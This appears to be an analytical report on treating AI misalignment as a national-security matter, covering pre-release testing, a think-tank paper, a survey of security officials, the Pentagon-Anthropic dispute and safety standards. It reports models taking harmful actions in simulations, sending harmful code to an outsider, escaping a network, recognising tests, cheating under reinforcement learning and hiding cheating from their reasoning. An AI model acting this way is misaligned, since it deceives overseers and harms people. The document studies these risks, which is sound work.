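Restricting access has benefits. Each additional tester adds an account that a spy could steal and a network from which an agent could escape, as AISI discovered in July. If a model can find thousands of unknown flaws, it also makes sense to let the people who maintain banks and power stations use it before criminals can, since a head start of a few weeks could prevent serious damage.

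These are good reasons to delay a public release but weaker reasons to exclude a few government testers. AISI's work does not slow down an American hospital that is installing patches. Testers can usually work with a model on the developer's servers, without holding a copy that somebody could steal. Theft from the developers themselves may be the larger danger, and withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI did not reduce it. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies lack security "that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models".

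Restricting who can run tests harms research on misalignment more than research on software flaws. If one competent tester finds a flaw in a program, anyone can confirm it by running the demonstration. Misaligned behaviour is usually measured as a rate, which depends on the scenarios the tester chose, the instructions the model received and whether it detected that it was being tested, so another team using different scenarios may get a very different number.

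In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 per cent. In AISI's scenarios, the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider fell from 60 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The two teams measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, and the improvement is more credible because both found it. But a reader might conclude from AISI's figures alone that the problem is nearly solved, which they would not conclude from Anthropic's. A university could help explain the gap by running both sets of scenarios on the same model, but it would need a version without the safeguards.

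A workable compromise would let US agencies test each model first but reserve time before launch for AISI and a few independent evaluators to test it on the developer's servers under strict monitoring. American defenders would keep their head start. Developers would have to finish their models somewhat earlier or release them somewhat later, and competition strongly discourages both.

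## Treating misalignment as a threat to national security

Giving AISI access to a model before launch would help alignment research only if governments also tested for misalignment. One way to persuade them is to argue that misaligned systems threaten national security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this argument to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in March 2026.

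### The argument for security agencies

In *Off Target* (2026), CNAS expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on what armed forces can do with AI. It argues that until recently, models were not capable enough for important work, so it mattered less whether anyone could trust them. As models improve, officers will want to give them more access. An intelligence assistant is more useful if it can read more classified files, and a planning system is more useful if it connects to the command network.

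Misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability. A more capable version of an unreliable targeting system hits the right targets more often, but if the system has learned to aim at the wrong things, a more capable version gets better at hitting those. Tests may not reveal which problem a system has. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

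Another problem is that newer models can recognize a test. In some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness. CNAS attributes some misalignment to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks and so also rewards undetected cheating.

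War probably makes these problems worse, because enemies deliberately create situations that nobody trained the system for. Military users also need a model that can keep secrets and deceive an enemy when authorized, without deceiving its own side. CNAS worries most about models that could hack their way out and copy themselves to other computers, and about models that help build their successors and might pass on their faults.

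Companies have commercial reasons to work on alignment, but competition pushes them to spend on visible abilities first. CNAS concludes that the government should pay for basic research through civilian and defence agencies, and buy models from at least two independent developers so that one model's faults do not affect every system. It also wants CAISI to add alignment to its areas of focus.

The argument has grown stronger since March, when CNAS conceded that misalignment had been more severe in experiments than in real use. Four months later, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. But most of the reasoning applies equally to a hospital or a bank. The national security framing mainly adds money, urgency and access to models, and it may also bring secrecy. Several of the paper's proposals do not require secrecy, such as National Science Foundation grants and support for independent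 evaluators. Others, such as giving experts security clearances in advance and building test environments that imitate military systems, would probably favour people already close to the government.

The paper also shows why an agency needs people who understand alignment before it makes rules. An agency buying models might sensibly reject any model whose written reasoning mentions cheating. Developers could then train the model to leave out such thoughts while it continued to cheat, and the agency would lose its best warning sign.

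### What the government has paid for

The Trump administration had accepted part of this case before CNAS made it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier models well, which makes them hard to use in defence. It called for a programme on interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internals), control and robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, was to lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

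Two related DARPA projects began before the plan, so they are not evidence that it led to new funding. AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. SABER is building a team to attack military AI systems and find their weaknesses, and it deals mainly with threats from enemies. In March 2026, CNAS was still urging DARPA and other agencies to look for promising research to fund under the plan, which suggests that the call had not yet led to much. Britain's Alignment Project, by contrast, had chosen 60 projects by then.

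Congress has concentrated on testing. The defence authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them. Testing under these rules could catch a misaligned model, but the rules would not fund research on how to train a better one.

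### What security professionals think

In securitization theory, CNAS is making a securitizing move, and its main audience is people who work in national security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them in *AI and the Future of National Security*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank. Eighty-seven per cent had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026, mostly online.

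The sample does not represent the whole profession. The researchers invited 350 people through their own networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Among participants, 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrolled superintelligence, supported the survey. Coefficient Giving, another foundation concerned about AI risk, funded the CNAS paper.

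Seventy-two per cent of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among their top three threats, the highest share for any threat. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third, at 39 per cent. But many respondents thought loss of control quite likely when asked about it directly. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent.

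The survey's web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, misreports this result as 33 per cent of respondents expecting loss of control. In fact, 87 per cent gave it a probability of at least 10 per cent. The page also indicates that the question was about an irreversible loss of control. Only 26 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent to AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Many respondents apparently imagine a loss of control that does serious harm without killing that many people.

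The most quoted finding is that 61 per cent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they considered acceptable. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it describes about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates may have been slightly below their limits.

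Respondents were also unsure whether anyone could stop a system that had exceeded its limits. Among those who answered the questions on cyber security, 48 per cent said this would depend entirely on how people had set the system up, and nobody was highly confident. The survey closed just before the incidents of July 2026 became public, so the incidents did not influence these answers.

The results suggest that officials would listen to a warning about misalignment, even though they think of enemies first. Some respondents added that the government has no procedure for acting on such a warning. As one complained, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

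### Whose intentions count

An agency that agrees to study alignment must still define it. CNAS calls a system aligned if it pursues the objectives people intend. The Pentagon's lexicon defines alignment as how far models "represent human preferences or values". Neither definition specifies whose intentions or values count.

A definition of alignment that covers both developers and users works only when the two agree. Suppose an officer asks a model to search the phone records of a million Americans, but its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. The officer will call the model reliable if it obeys. Refusing would keep it within its developer's limits but fail its user. The refusal may make the public safer, or less safe if the search would have stopped an attack.

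The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy weighs alignment against speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A few weeks later, the department's contract talks with Anthropic broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for either, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

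The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might compromise its systems. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said Claude would "pollute" the defence supply chain. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

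There is a good case for the government's position. Soldiers who rely on a model need to know that it will keep working the same way, and a company that disapproves of a mission might change the model or withdraw it. Voters can remove a government that misuses force, but not Anthropic's executives. If every supplier set its own conditions, private companies would be making part of the country's defence policy.

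The argument against this is that every developer influences its models by training them. A company that trains a model to obey every order has shaped it as much as one that trains it to refuse some. If influence alone makes a supplier dangerous, no AI company is safe to buy from. The worry about later changes to a model is more specific, and the Pentagon could address much of it by running a fixed copy on its own computers and testing each update. The Pentagon could also have bought from another company.

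Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Reliability of this kind is the narrow sense of alignment that a commander should care about. A buyer benefits when a developer warns that its product is unfit for a task, and a buyer that punishes such warnings will probably hear fewer of them.

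The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the other case, but the September ruling in that case still stood in mid-November. That ruling concerns one company and one statute and does not restrict alignment research, but it could make developers more cautious about telling the government which orders their models will refuse.

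Security professionals are closer to Anthropic's view than the dispute might suggest. In the survey, 56 per cent supported a ban on lethal systems that act without human authorization, and 52 per cent supported a ban on AI in mass surveillance. After the dispute, members of Congress introduced several bills to write similar limits into law, and in July a Senate committee approved language that would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. If Congress passed such limits, soldiers and developers would at least work under the same rules, set by elected representatives.

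### The nation or humanity

The Pentagon and Anthropic both wanted the United States to lead in AI. A broader dispute is whether countries should treat advanced AI as a national contest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that they have little choice. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and improve so quickly that whoever controlled them would gain a decisive military advantage. He concluded that the United States had to build such systems first, stop China from stealing the models, and eventually bring the work under government control.

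Aschenbrenner also presented secrecy and speed as a plan for safety. He argued that a lead of one or two years would let the United States spend an extra six months on alignment at the most dangerous stage, which a lead of only two months would not allow.

His critics reply that a government is unlikely to use its lead this way, because officials who believe the nation's survival depends on supremacy will find reasons to keep going and may imagine a close rival when there is none. The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, and in the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. The critics also object that the essay barely considers a pause or a joint international project. It mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, which shows its emphasis but not that its advice is wrong.

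The critics take much of their theory from Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist. In his dissertation, he asks why states so often fail to protect humanity from dangers that people create. According to the abstract, reprinted in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the great powers can see such a danger as a threat to everyone or as part of their own rivalry, and macrosecuritization fails when they fear each other more than they fear the danger. Sears thought the outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the state, and what leaders believe about the threat.

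His first case is the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would run the most dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Neither would accept being the weaker side in the meantime, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

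The second case, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, went better because the great powers agreed to ban a whole class of weapons. But Belfield (2023), a Cambridge colleague of Sears, doubts in the tribute *Nathan Sears* that it was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. National interest also helped produce the treaty. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal and poorer countries might copy them cheaply.

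The third case is AI from 2014 onwards, which was still unfolding when Sears wrote. With only three cases, one disputed and one incomplete, Sears can't separate the effect of the framing from that of the rivalry behind it. Stalin and Truman had good reasons to distrust each other whatever language their diplomats used. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue instead that atomic control failed because policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global dangers, treating them as lasting conditions. Sears's cases show that a national framing can crowd out cooperation, but not how often it does.

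Giving up the atomic bomb was harder for a nuclear power than giving up germ weapons, because the bomb was useful and germ weapons were of little use. A misaligned AI system resembles a germ weapon, because a state gains nothing from a system it cannot control. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) makes a related point about nuclear weapons, that national security requires humanity to survive. Rival governments therefore have selfish reasons to share methods for detecting and preventing misalignment. But they also want the abilities that make a misaligned system dangerous, and a method that makes a model more trustworthy may make it a better weapon.

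Speaking for humanity has its own dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, find that Sears largely favored using security to get attention for existential risks. The dispute over flu samples shows why one might be less positive, since American diplomats appealed to everyone's safety while asking Indonesia to supply viruses without any promise of vaccines in return. Sears seems to have shared some of this unease when he asked, in remarks that Belfield quotes, "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

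### Whether security talk weakens safety standards

Other critics object that the security framing lowers the standard of safety that governments demand. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, compare AI with older dangerous technologies. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, American engineers developed methods for deciding how much nuclear risk was acceptable, so rivalry did not force them to give up on safety. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations now invoke a race with China to justify vaguer tests, and so decide for themselves how many deaths are tolerable.

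They contrast those tests with *safety integrity levels*, which engineers use to state how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it. The strictest of the four levels allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and the weakest allows up to one in ten. An AI programming assistant that lied about its tests in 3 of 100 trials would qualify only for the weakest. To be 95 per cent confident that an assistant met the strictest level, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and even then a model that detects tests might behave differently afterwards.

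Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a general score cannot show whether a model is fit for a particular military task. CNAS also wants tests that imitate real operating conditions. Khlaaf and Myers West have weaker support for their claim about causes, because they argue from definitions and examples rather than comparing standards before and after security language took hold. They describe the Israeli army's use of poorly tested AI to help choose targets in Gaza, but an army at war might have done this without any influence from AI safety researchers. They also dismiss fears about what models might do on their own as speculative, a position that has been harder to defend since July 2026. Better evidence for their view appeared after they wrote, when the Pentagon stated in its strategy that speed mattered more than alignment.

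In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the belief that dropping safeguards makes a country more secure. He argues that any lead gained this way is brief, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a later estimate of about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. These figures compare test scores, and models with similar scores can still differ in an important ability such as hacking. A lead of a few months may also matter a great deal if defenders use it to repair their software.

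The drafting of Executive Order 14409 allows a more direct comparison. Concern about a rival weakened the standard, and the signed order gave the government much less time with new models than an early draft had. But concern about hacking was the reason there was an order at all. Security framing seems to lower standards when people fear a competitor's progress and to raise them when people fear the model itself. This is an argument for describing misalignment as a danger in its own right.

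### One word for safety and security

Other governments may mean different things by these words. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China. They used a program that moved a 15-term window through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. They then scored each pair of terms from −1 to 1, where zero means the two appeared together as often as chance would predict. They also mapped the terms in each set of texts as a network to see which had the most links and which were linked to other influential terms.

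| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* |
| Most influential terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest companion of "safety" | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name. The EU certifies AI as a product, the United States manages it as a system that might fail in a particular industry, and China supervises it as part of the social order. If so, an international agreement on "AI safety" could conceal deep disagreement.

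The European result is fairly solid, because "safety" and "health" share 715 windows, which overlap but probably represent several dozen passages. The American result is fragile, because "safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts and "robustness" falls within just 15 of the overlapping windows. A single use of a word normally falls within exactly 15 windows, so this result probably depends on one passage. The American texts also include President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, and they cover little of the turn towards security since then. All three sets of texts describe written policy, which officials may not follow.

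The researchers list roughly 50 leading terms for each government, and neither misalignment nor loss of control is among them. Their absence depends partly on which phrases the researchers chose to track, but it fits the impression that official texts up to 2025 were mostly about other risks.

Some of the apparent fusion of safety and security in the Chinese network comes from the language. *Anquan* means both, so the Chinese network has one large hub where the English ones have two smaller terms. Chinese officials can still tell an accident from an attack, just as English speakers can distinguish kinds of "risk". But the single word makes it easy to put safety and security under one authority, and to shift from one to the other without saying so.

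By late 2026, China's use of the word "security" plainly covered misalignment too. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* appeared in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

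The essay presents humanity as being in danger, which gives Chinese and American officials a common subject. It is weaker evidence about research, since a journal can publish a warning about a danger that no ministry funds anyone to study. The name of a Chinese institute wouldn't reveal much either, because Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security". Britain's AISI could have kept the same Chinese name when it changed from "Safety" to "Security". An institute's staff, budget and publications are better evidence of which risks it studies.
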